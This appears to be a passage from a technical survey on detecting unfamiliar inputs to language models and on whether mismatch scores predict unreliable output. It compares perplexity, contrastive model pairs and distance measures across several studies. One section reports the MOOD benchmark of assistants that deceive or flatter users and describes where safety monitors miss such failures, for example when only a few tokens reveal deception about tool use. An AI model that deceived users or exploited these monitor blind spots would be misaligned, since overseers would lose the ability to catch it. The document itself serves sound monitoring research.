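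### Changes of style and changes of topic

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of change. A background shift changes the style, genre or setting but leaves the classes the same. For example, a system that judges whether film reviews are positive might receive book reviews, which use much the same words of praise. A semantic shift changes the features that determine the class, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers.

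The perplexity of a fine-tuned GPT-2 model detected foreign text better than the confidence of a RoBERTa classifier on 11 of 12 pairs of datasets with a background shift. Confidence was measured as the classifier's highest class probability. With SST-2 as the domain and IMDB as the foreign text, for instance, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.979 and confidence had 0.662. Confidence was better on both semantic shifts, with AUROCs of 0.789 against 0.602 on new topics in the news and 0.888 against 0.754 on new categories of Wikipedia text.

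A classifier learns to ignore anything that does not help it choose between classes, including most differences in style. A language model has to predict every word, so its perplexity reflects both style and topic, and a change of topic may affect only a few words. Arora and colleagues did not test the pair, but the pair's weak results on AG News also fit this explanation.

The kind of mismatch that distances detect best depends on the model that supplies the representations. In Uppaal and colleagues' experiments, representations from a general pretrained model worked best for detecting changes of source, while those from a model fine-tuned on class labels worked best for detecting new topics.

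Both of Arora and colleagues' methods failed on some changes to the inputs. When the foreign inputs were ordinary ones with "and true is true" added five times, confidence had an AUROC of 0.516. Perplexity had an AUROC of only 0.196, because repetition is easy to predict. A pair might not solve this problem, since both models would predict the repeated words easily and those words would add little to the difference.

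### Using only what fine-tuning added

Salimbeni, Craighero and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond fine-tuning*, looked for a representation that focuses on the domain without requiring a classifier. They used LoRA to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on MedMCQA, a collection of medical multiple-choice questions. At each point where LoRA is attached, it computes a short vector from the model's activations and uses it to adjust the layer's output. They collected these vectors, each with 16 numbers, from two points in each of the 32 layers and averaged them over the input's tokens.

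Developers usually merge the added weights into the original ones after training, which makes the model faster but removes these vectors. The method therefore requires developers to keep the weights separate.

The foreign questions came from MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects. The background for the relative distance was PubMedQA, a collection of questions about biomedical research. The table shows the AUROC.

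| Subject of the foreign questions | Perplexity | Mahalanobis, last layer | Relative Mahalanobis, last layer | Mahalanobis, LoRA | Relative Mahalanobis, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 0.651 | 0.428 | 0.688 | 0.814 | 0.828 |
| Anatomy | 0.383 | 0.312 | 0.730 | 0.733 | 0.762 |
| College biology | 0.654 | 0.774 | 0.998 | 0.890 | 0.998 |
| Computer science | 0.587 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.993 |
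| Professional law | 0.712 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.999 |

Every distance detected computer science and law almost perfectly. For the three subjects close to medicine, the plain distance in the last layer was unreliable, and using either a background set or the LoRA vectors improved it considerably. Adding the background set to the LoRA vectors helped little except in biology.

It is debatable whether a medical model's detector should flag questions about anatomy or clinical knowledge. A high AUROC on these subjects may partly reflect differences in phrasing between the two collections of questions.

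The LoRA vectors come from the only part of the fine-tuned model that the base model lacks, so they are a kind of internal counterpart to the log-probability difference. Salimbeni and colleagues could also have calculated that difference by switching the added weights off, but they report only a single model's perplexity, so their experiment does not show whether the vectors or the difference works better. The best direct evidence is Shaheen and Mendelson's test on AG News, in which a detector based on internal features clearly beat the pair.

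### Distances in text generation

Translation systems and chatbots have no natural classes, so developers usually have to fit a single cloud. Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) found in *RAINPROOF* that the representations in such systems do not form the single bell-shaped cloud that the Mahalanobis distance assumes. The distance still worked, with an average AUROC of 0.78 when translation systems received text from another domain, such as medicine or law, and 0.92 when they received a related language, such as Catalan instead of Spanish.

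The average log-probability that the systems gave to their own translations scored only 0.73 and 0.78. However, Darrin and colleagues' method, which compares the systems' output probabilities with those for known in-domain text, scored 0.86 on changes of domain, better than the distance between internal representations. Internal representations are therefore not always the better source of evidence.

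### Newer tests

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) uses nearest neighbours to detect harmful prompts. Its detector learns from about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones, which it treats as out-of-domain. Three general-purpose text encoders each produce a representation of the prompt, and the detector calculates four features from each representation. One feature is whether the prompt falls within the usual neighbour distance of any safe prompt. A simple statistical model then estimates how typical the twelve features are of safe text.

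The better of two versions of the pair had an AUROC of 0.963 to 0.994 on six collections of toxic text, compared with 0.556 to 0.653 for the relative Mahalanobis distance. But in a separate illustration in the paper, the plain Mahalanobis distance separated safe from toxic text with an AUROC of 0.944. The older methods' poor results may therefore depend heavily on the set-up.

Several of the toxic collections consist of social media posts, while the safe prompts are instructions to an assistant. The detector may therefore have responded to style as much as harm. It scored much lower on harmful prompts from two other collections, BeaverTails (0.608) and XSTest (0.580). DuoGuard, a classifier trained on harmful examples, scored 0.853 and 0.842 on them.

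Ganguly and colleagues call methods that use two language models "computationally prohibitive", but they did not test one. If the adapted model is already deployed, a pair needs only one extra pass. Their own detector needs three small encoders, and it slowed text generation by at most 6% when it checked the output every 20 tokens. Two of its four features depend on the other prompts in the batch, so the same prompt can get a different score in another batch.

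Distances did poorly with models that process computer code. In *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models and tested them on code that differed from their training data in various ways. The table shows the average AUROC on classification tasks.

| Change in the code | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | Classifier confidence |
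|---|---|---|---|
| Names and other tokens | 0.663 | 0.634 | 0.571 |
| Syntax | 0.585 | 0.576 | 0.556 |
| Different programmers | 0.515 | 0.531 | 0.514 |
| Different period | 0.555 | 0.574 | 0.510 |

The distances usually work better than confidence, but none of these scores would make a usable detector. The change in syntax reduced accuracy on one collection by 13 to 16 percentage points, so not all of the changes were harmless. The near-perfect results on newsgroup posts are therefore weak evidence of performance on subtler changes, in which the new inputs share most of their features with the old ones.

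When Shi and colleagues gave translation models code in a different programming language, the probability of the correct output detected the change with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.684 for a distance between internal representations. An operator could not use that probability in practice, because computing it requires the correct translation. The study did not test the contrastive pair, which requires only the input.

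### Choosing between them

The choice of method will often depend on access to the deployed model. Many commercial services do not reveal their models' internal activations, and some do not provide log-probabilities for the input. In either case, an operator can score the input with separate open models, although these may not share the deployed model's weaknesses. The table compares the pair with distances in a general model and in one fine-tuned on class labels.

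| | Contrastive pair | Distance, general model | Distance, model fine-tuned on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required access | Log-probabilities of the input's tokens under both models | Internal activations of one model and a sample of domain text | The same, plus class labels |
| Extra training | Fine-tuning one copy, unless it already exists | None, but the domain's averages and covariances must be calculated (40 seconds in Darrin and colleagues' tests) | Fine-tuning as a classifier, then the same calculation |
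| Cost per input | One pass through each model, or one extra pass if the adapted model is deployed | One pass through a model that can be small, plus the distance calculation (about 3 milliseconds in Darrin and colleagues' tests) | The distance calculation alone if the classifier is deployed, otherwise also one pass |
| Sensitivity to length | High if the score is a total; an average is noisy for short texts | No total over tokens, but representations can reflect length, and averaging can hide a short foreign passage | The same |
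| Kind of shift detected | Mainly background shift; weaker on new topics in a familiar style | Clear changes of source; weak on new topics within one source | New topics and classes; less reliable than a general model on distant text |

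## Does a mismatch score show that a model's output is unreliable?

A mismatch score indicates that an input is unfamiliar, but a model can still be right about such an input, and it can also be wrong about familiar ones. In tests of other detectors, the sources of text that looked most foreign often led to the worst output, but the scores poorly predicted which individual outputs were wrong. Researchers have barely tested contrastive pairs for this purpose. Chelba and colleagues found that a contrastive pair did not help them predict translation quality, but nearly all their sentences were in-domain.

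### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that people who want a safe system should judge a monitor by the errors it catches. By a monitor they mean a component that rejects a model's unsafe predictions while the model is in use. They define the model's scope as the set of inputs it gets right:

scope = all inputs x for which model(x) = correct answer(x)

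An ideal error monitor flags every input outside the scope, and an ideal mismatch detector flags every input outside the domain. The table shows what happens when an operator uses an ideal mismatch detector to catch errors.

| | Model is right | Model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | Accepted, correctly | Accepted, so the error gets through |
| Unfamiliar input | Rejected, so a good output is lost | Rejected, correctly |

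A translation is rarely just right or wrong, so the definition needs adjusting for text. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with vision-based aircraft landing, defines a model's scope as the inputs on which it is acceptably accurate. The operator of a translation system could similarly set a minimum acceptable quality.

The domain depends only on the training data, while the scope also depends on the model. If two translation systems were trained on the same text, an ideal mismatch detector would flag the same inputs for both, even if one translated recipes well and the other translated them badly.

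Guérin and colleagues add that nobody can say exactly where a domain ends. They brightened photographs from CIFAR-10 in steps, and a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Any of these steps could count as the start of unfamiliar input. At the first step, a detector that rejected every brightened photograph would discard about four correct answers for each error it caught.

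Researchers simulated a perfect detector, using the known source of each image, to find out how many errors mismatch detection could catch at best. They ran 54 tests, combining three collections of familiar images with nine sets of foreign ones each and using two networks. In 18 tests, the foreign images showed things that belonged to none of the network's classes, so the network was bound to be wrong about them. The perfect detector caught less than 93% of all errors in the median of these 18 tests, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. It caught a smaller share when the foreign images were blurred, brightened, pixelated or deliberately altered to cause errors, and it also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

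The 93% figure depends on how common foreign images are. Suppose a model is right about 93.7% of familiar images and wrong about all foreign ones. If it receives equal numbers of each, a perfect mismatch detector catches 94% of its errors. In the earlier example of a service that receives 10,000 ordinary inputs and 100 foreign ones a day, the same model would make 630 errors on ordinary inputs and 100 on foreign ones, so the detector would catch only 14% of its errors.

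Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, and the ranking depended on whether the monitors were judged on catching errors or foreign images. One monitor, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the internal representations of the training images and flags any input whose representation falls outside them. It caught the largest share of errors but not of foreign images. An operator who chose a monitor by its published AUROC for foreign inputs might therefore pick the wrong one for catching errors.

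A monitor can also miss errors because of the data used to fit it. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), which uses the same error-based definition, notes that classifiers usually get some of their own training examples wrong. One of Guérin and colleagues' networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. When they left such images out while fitting a simple version of Outside-the-Box, the average share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, and its precision stayed at about 68%. A contrastive pair could have the same problem. If the fine-tuning text includes a type of document that the deployed model handles badly, the pair will score new documents of that type as familiar. Leaving that type out of the fine-tuning text might help, if the adapted model is not also the deployed one.

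### The case for detecting mismatch anyway

Defenders of mismatch detection can accept much of this argument, because it concerns how to test monitors rather than how to build them. Guérin and colleagues themselves write that most mismatch detectors can serve as error monitors unchanged. A contrastive pair might do well when tested as an error monitor.

The test is easy to run for image classification, where researchers have labelled datasets and can count mistakes automatically. For summaries and translations, people usually have to grade the outputs. A team that has just deployed a system in a new field may have no graded outputs, but it can calculate a mismatch score on the first day. This is a good reason to use the score until graded outputs are available, but it doesn't show that the score identifies unreliable output.

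In some applications, unfamiliar input guarantees a wrong answer. A digital assistant that must assign every request to one of 150 intents will be wrong whenever a request matches none of them, so detecting such a request also detects an error. The contrastive pair's results on ROSTD, SNIPS and CLINC150 are therefore direct evidence about reliability, at least for assistants that cannot answer "none of these". But translation systems and chatbots don't choose from a fixed list of answers, so they may handle a new kind of text well.

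Mismatch could also matter because it makes other warning signs, such as low confidence, less reliable. An operator may have checked that a model's confidence predicts its errors, but usually only on familiar text. If confidence predicts errors less well on unfamiliar text, the operator needs to know when such text arrives, even if the mismatch score cannot identify individual errors. Experiments with summaries support this argument.

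### Detectors built on classifiers

Guérin and colleagues doubt that finding foreign inputs is the right goal, and Li, Lu and colleagues (*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, 2025) doubt that detectors built on classifiers can achieve it. A classifier learns only what it needs to tell its own classes apart. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. The network represented dogs and cats almost identically, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

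Detectors based on a classifier's uncertainty fail for a different reason. A classifier may be unsure about a familiar photograph because it shows several objects, and sure about a foreign one because it has the features of a known class. When familiar photographs had several valid labels, uncertainty separated them from foreign ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

Li and colleagues found the same problem with text. They used BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which was right on 96.3% of familiar sentence pairs. When they set the uncertainty threshold so that 95% of familiar pairs passed, more than 95% of the pairs from one foreign collection, SNLI, also passed, as did more than 92% from another, QNLI. However, SNLI poses the same task as the training data, so BART may have judged many of its pairs correctly. Accepting those pairs would be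 a failure by Li and colleagues' standard but a success by Guérin and colleagues'.

Larger models reduced the problem only slowly. Li and colleagues estimated the best possible result by training a simple classifier on representations of both familiar and foreign images, although a real detector could not train on both. Even with a very large vision model, this classifier could not fully separate ImageNet photographs from a similar foreign collection because some of their representations overlapped.

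Li and colleagues' argument against classifiers does not apply to a pair of language models, because a language model has to predict every token. They also criticise detectors that use one generative model, because these estimate only how probable an input is under the domain, not the likelihood ratio between a foreign source and the domain. A contrastive pair estimates a ratio of this kind, so it at least addresses the question they want detectors to answer.

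One way to help a classifier recognise foreign inputs is to add a class for "anything else", but the result depends on the examples chosen for that class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. The network recognised bottles and cans as foreign but could not do so accurately for hamsters and mice, which looked more like porcupines. The same concern applies to Zhang and colleagues' method, in which the base model serves as the "anything else" class. General language is far more varied than cups and skyscrapers, but the pair's poor result on spam text messages suggests that it does not cover everything.

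Li and colleagues also question whether developers should always want detection. People would often prefer a model that handles a noisy image or a new hospital's scans well to one that only flags them. Some detection methods make models worse at handling such inputs. When Li and colleagues trained a network to be uncertain about a set of foreign images, its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10%. A contrastive pair avoids this loss of accuracy because it needs no change to the deployed model. Guérin and colleagues' objection still applies, because even a perfect estimate of where a text came from would not show whether the model handles it well.

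### Foreign articles and bad summaries

Ren, who had led the work on bacterial DNA, later studied both questions in models that generate text. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned PEGASUS, a summarisation model, on BBC articles with short summaries, then gave it articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, personal stories from Reddit and chat dialogues. PEGASUS is old and small by current standards, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest.

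The researchers compared two kinds of score. One was the summary's perplexity under the model that wrote it, which reflects the model's confidence. The other was the relative Mahalanobis distance, calculated from the model's representations of either the article or the summary, with general web text as the background. For each source, three people rated each of 100 summaries from 1 to 5, and the researchers used the median rating.

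The correlations in the table are Kendall rank correlations. Each is the probability that the score and the human ratings agree on which of two randomly chosen summaries is better, minus the probability that they disagree. A positive value means that better summaries tended to have lower perplexity or distance. The distance columns use representations of the summaries.

| Source | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, distance | Average human rating | Correlation with rating, perplexity | Correlation with rating, distance |
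|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC (the domain) | – | – | 3.5 | 0.256 | 0.053 |
| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.424 | 0.958 | 3.1 | 0.186 | 0.177 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.998 | 2.3 | 0.081 | 0.214 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.851 | 0.998 | 1.9 | 0.068 | 0.314 |

Perplexity failed to separate the CNN and Daily Mail articles from the BBC articles, and tended to be slightly lower on the CNN and Daily Mail ones. The distance separated the two groups almost perfectly. But it separated dialogues from BBC articles only a little better, although the model summarised dialogues very badly and the other publishers' news nearly as well as the BBC's. A high AUROC therefore shows that two sources are easy to tell apart, not that the model fails on one of them. Rejecting every input that looked different from the BBC articles would have discarded many acceptable news summaries.

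But some of those summaries were useless. For several CNN and Daily Mail stories, including one about a man who jumped into a creek to escape the police, the model wrote only "All images are copyrighted."

The correlations support the argument that mismatch undermines other warning signs. On BBC articles, a correlation of 0.256 means that perplexity and the raters agreed on about 63% of pairs, ignoring ties. On dialogues, 0.068 means they agreed on about 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance. With only 100 summaries per source, a correlation below about 0.13 could easily be due to chance, so perplexity may have no value as a warning sign on dialogues.

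Ren and colleagues therefore combined the scores. One version used linear regression to predict quality from perplexity and both distances. A simpler version added the percentile ranks of perplexity and one distance, so a summary with a higher perplexity than 40% of the others and a greater distance than 95% would score 135 out of 200. Across all four sources together, the correlation with human ratings was 0.300 for perplexity alone, 0.385 for the output distance alone, 0.415 for the simpler version with the output distance, and 0.422 for the regression.

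These pooled figures make the distances look better at judging individual summaries than they are. The distance based on the articles had a correlation of 0.336 with the ratings across all sources, but only between −0.033 and 0.133 within each source. It mostly reflected which source an article came from, and the sources differed in average quality. That helps an operator with mixed traffic withhold the worst kinds of text first, but it offers almost no help in choosing between two BBC articles. The distance based on the summaries did better within the Reddit stories and dialogues, perhaps because bad summaries look different from good ones.

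Ren and colleagues use such scores for what they call selective generation, in which the system withholds the outputs with the worst scores and releases the rest. As they withheld more outputs, the combined score removed dialogues and Reddit stories first and kept nearly all the news summaries until about 30% of outputs were gone. At almost every share withheld, the outputs kept by the combined score had the highest average quality.

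They did not test a contrastive pair. A pair could replace the distance in the combined score, since both compare the domain with a general background, but it would have to predict quality both within each source and across sources.

### Foreign text that a model translates well

Ren and colleagues repeated the experiment with an English–French translation model trained on standard public translation data. The table gives the AUROC of the relative distance computed from the English sentences, and the translation quality measured by BLEURT, an automatic score that agrees fairly well with human judgments.

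| Source | AUROC | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.389 | 0.781 |
| News from 2014 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| Held-out text from the domain | – | 0.674 |
| Medicine | 0.840 | 0.643 |
| Information technology | 0.959 | 0.588 |
| Subtitles | 0.969 | 0.552 |
| Koran | 0.957 | 0.491 |

The legal text was labeled out-of-domain because it came from a different collection. None of the methods Ren and colleagues tried detected it, and the highest AUROC was 0.511. Yet the model translated it better than text from any other source. Of the distinct words in the legal text, 48.8% also occurred in the training data, compared with 45.4% for held-out text from the training domain. The detectors were wrong according to the label, but an operator who cares about translation quality would have been right to accept the legal text.

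The distance detected news from 2014 fairly well, even though translations of that news scored higher than translations of the held-out domain text. Some of the differences in quality may reflect how hard the texts were to translate rather than how familiar they were.

Sources with greater distances had worse translations fairly consistently. Within individual sources, distance again predicted quality poorly, with correlations of −0.071 to 0.197, compared with 0.222 to 0.389 for the perplexity of the translation. Perplexity also lost less of its usefulness on out-of-domain text than it had in summarisation. With all sources pooled, adding distance to perplexity raised the correlation with quality from 0.286 to 0.361.

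### Distance as a predictor of individual errors

Distance did worse in a test with newer models. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had language models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters choose from fixed lists of options, such as the possible topics of a news item. They predicted whether each choice was wrong using only the distance of the input's representation from familiar examples. The AUROC was 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger one, compared with about 0.75 and 0.80 for scores based mainly on the model's uncertainty.

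Adding distance to the uncertainty score made the score less dependable. In each test, the system had to decline enough inputs to keep the error rate on the rest below a limit of 5%, 10% or 20%. With distance added, the error rate exceeded the limit in 20 of 81 tests for the smaller model, up from 16, and in 19 of 81 for the larger one, up from 9.

Saeed and colleagues explain that they trained the score on two foreign datasets, from which it learned that models usually answer distant inputs incorrectly. This pattern held for customer messages to a bank, where the smaller model had to choose from 77 intents and its accuracy fell to 19.2%, from 78.5% on familiar tasks. It did not hold for an easier collection of requests, which looked distant but caused few errors, or for general-knowledge questions that resembled the familiar ones but that the models confidently got wrong.

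Saeed and colleagues' results probably differ from Ren and colleagues' because the test data differed. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, quality mostly fell as texts became less like the training data, so a score that identified the source also predicted quality. Saeed and colleagues included sources that did not follow this pattern. An operator who has never graded outputs from a new source cannot know whether that source will follow it.

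Confidence was also unreliable on its own. On the bank messages and a collection of financial news, 30–60% of the smaller model's choices were wrong even among the 5% it was most confident about. The operator would have wanted a warning that these inputs were foreign, so Saeed and colleagues used distance to identify foreign inputs and gave them a separate confidence threshold, which was meant to be stricter. The results hardly changed, partly because that threshold was often no stricter than the ordinary one.

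### Unforeseen failures in conversations

A mismatch detector may be most useful alongside a classifier that already catches known problems. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. Their benchmark, MOOD ("Misalignment Out Of Distribution"), contains conversations in which an AI assistant behaves badly, for example by deceiving or excessively flattering the user.

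Commercial safety classifiers are trained on so many examples of bad behaviour that researchers can hardly find a type that is missing from their training data. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own on about 85,000 conversations, deliberately left out seven types of failure, and tested whether monitors could detect those types. They set every threshold so that 1% of familiar, safe conversations caused a false alarm.

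They compared the classifier alone with combinations that also used mismatch scores:

combined score = classifier score + weight × mismatch score

The chosen weight was the largest that did not reduce detection of familiar failures, so choosing it required no examples of the unforeseen ones. The table shows results for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google. The last column is the share of harmless Swahili conversations that each monitor flagged.

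| Monitor | Unforeseen failures caught | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Safety classifier | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With both | 45.7% | 97.8% |

The classifier caught 90.8% of familiar types of failure but fewer than half of the unforeseen ones. Both mismatch scores improved detection of the unforeseen failures, though more than half were still missed. The improvement was large compared with the gain from using a bigger model. In another family of models, the best combination with 1.5 billion parameters did at least as well as a classifier with about 20 times as many. More varied training examples were not a reliable substitute, because training the classifier on six of the seven failure types clearly improved detection of the seventh in only some cases.

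The Swahili conversations were machine translations of safe, familiar ones, so only the language had changed. The distance flagged 98.4% of them, which is almost perfect for detecting mismatch but would have made it unusable as a safety monitor for Swahili speakers. Perplexity missed most of the unfamiliar text, so it suited the operator's actual purpose better.

Feng and colleagues largely solved the problem by adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the examples from which they calculated the distance. The share flagged fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and the monitor still caught 44.8% of unforeseen failures. This fix needs few examples, but it works for only one kind of text at a time, and someone must first notice the false alarms and confirm that the conversations are harmless.

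Perplexity had a different weakness, in that it did not help when only a few tokens revealed the failure. Feng and colleagues averaged it over the whole conversation, which dilutes such tokens, as it did the recipe in the earlier contract example. For two kinds of deception about the use of software tools, adding perplexity lowered the share caught from 0.6% and 2.8% to 0.1%. A sliding window might preserve such a signal, but they did not test one. Perplexity did help when a large part of the assistant's reply was unusual, as with excessive flattery, where the share caught rose from 49.9% to 58.6%.

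MOOD does not test the contrastive pair, because its perplexity came from a single model, which Feng and colleagues fine-tuned on safe conversations. They also had the original model, so they could have subtracted its log-probabilities to form a pair like Zhang and colleagues'. This might reduce false alarms on conversations that are hard to predict, such as those full of names and numbers. It might not help with Swahili, because fine-tuning mostly on English conversations would probably improve a model's predictions less on Swahili than on English. The pair would then correctly detect a mismatch, but a harmless one.

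### Harmful and harmless shifts

A change in the incoming text raises a system's error rate only if it brings in more of the text that the system handles badly. If the system's chance of error on each input stays the same, the change in its error rate is:

change = sum over all inputs of [new probability − old probability] × chance of error

A mismatch detector responds to changes in the mix of inputs, but it doesn't measure the chance of error. Suppose a translation service makes errors on 1% of weather reports, 5% of contracts and 60% of poems. The KL divergence of the new mix from the old one, in nats, measures how much the traffic has changed, but it doesn't take these error rates into account.

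| Traffic | Weather reports | Contracts | Poems | Error rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old mix | 30% | 60% | 10% | 9.3% | 0 |
| Many more weather reports | 80% | 15% | 5% | 4.6% | 0.54 |
| Somewhat more poems | 25% | 55% | 20% | 15.0% | 0.05 |

The increase in weather reports is about twelve times as large as the increase in poems, and a detector would flag it much sooner. But the added weather reports halve the error rate, while the added poems raise it by more than half.

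Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tested how well monitors distinguish harmful from harmless shifts. They used TabPFN and TabICL, two models that make predictions from tables of data. Seven of their 14 datasets contained a harmful shift, defined as one that lowered accuracy by more than about 4.8 percentage points. On the other seven, accuracy fell by less or rose.

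The CALD monitor briefly fine-tunes the last part of the model to stay correct on a small set of familiar, labelled examples while contradicting its own earlier predictions on a new batch. These goals conflict when the new batch is also familiar, so the loss on the labelled examples stays high. If the batch is very different, the model can meet both goals and the loss falls. CALD raises an alarm when the loss is lower than in nearly all of 50 trial runs on familiar data.

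The table shows their results, averaged over the seven datasets of each kind, with thresholds set to give a 5% false alarm rate when nothing has changed.

| Monitor | Alarms on harmful shifts | Alarms on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 86% | 86% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 64% | 87% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 65% | 39% |
| Classifier confidence | 95% | 55% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 53% |
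| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 43% |

The nearest-neighbour monitor raised alarms equally often whether or not the shift was harmful. On one dataset, it flagged every batch even though the model's accuracy rose by 9.4 percentage points. The relative distance raised fewer alarms on harmless shifts but missed about a third of the harmful batches. CALD with TabICL had the best balance, although its advantage over plain confidence was modest and it still flagged 43% of harmless batches. Its results may slightly overstate its performance, since Nguyen and colleagues used known shifted data to choose a setting for each dataset. However, they report similar average detection with one fixed setting.

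They also prove that no monitor of this general type can track harm perfectly. A model loses accuracy only when more inputs fall where it makes mistakes, but a monitor based on internal representations also reacts to changes elsewhere. In their experiments, large harmless changes caused alarms, though small ones usually did not.

Their monitors judged batches of 128 inputs from tables, or from images and text that other models had converted into numbers. None of the monitors used a pair of language models, but the same reasoning applies to a pair, because neither model receives any information about whether an output was correct. Fine-tuning one model on a new kind of text shows that the text contains regularities the other had not learned, but the deployed system might not need those regularities to do its job.

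Operators can check whether flagged outputs are less reliable by grading a sample of them and comparing the error rate with the rate on ordinary inputs. Fifty outputs are enough to distinguish an error rate of around 10% from one of around 40%. If 5 of the 50 are wrong, the true rate is plausibly between 3% and 22%, and if 20 are wrong, it is plausibly between 26% and 55%. The result may not hold for kinds of text that aren't in the sample.
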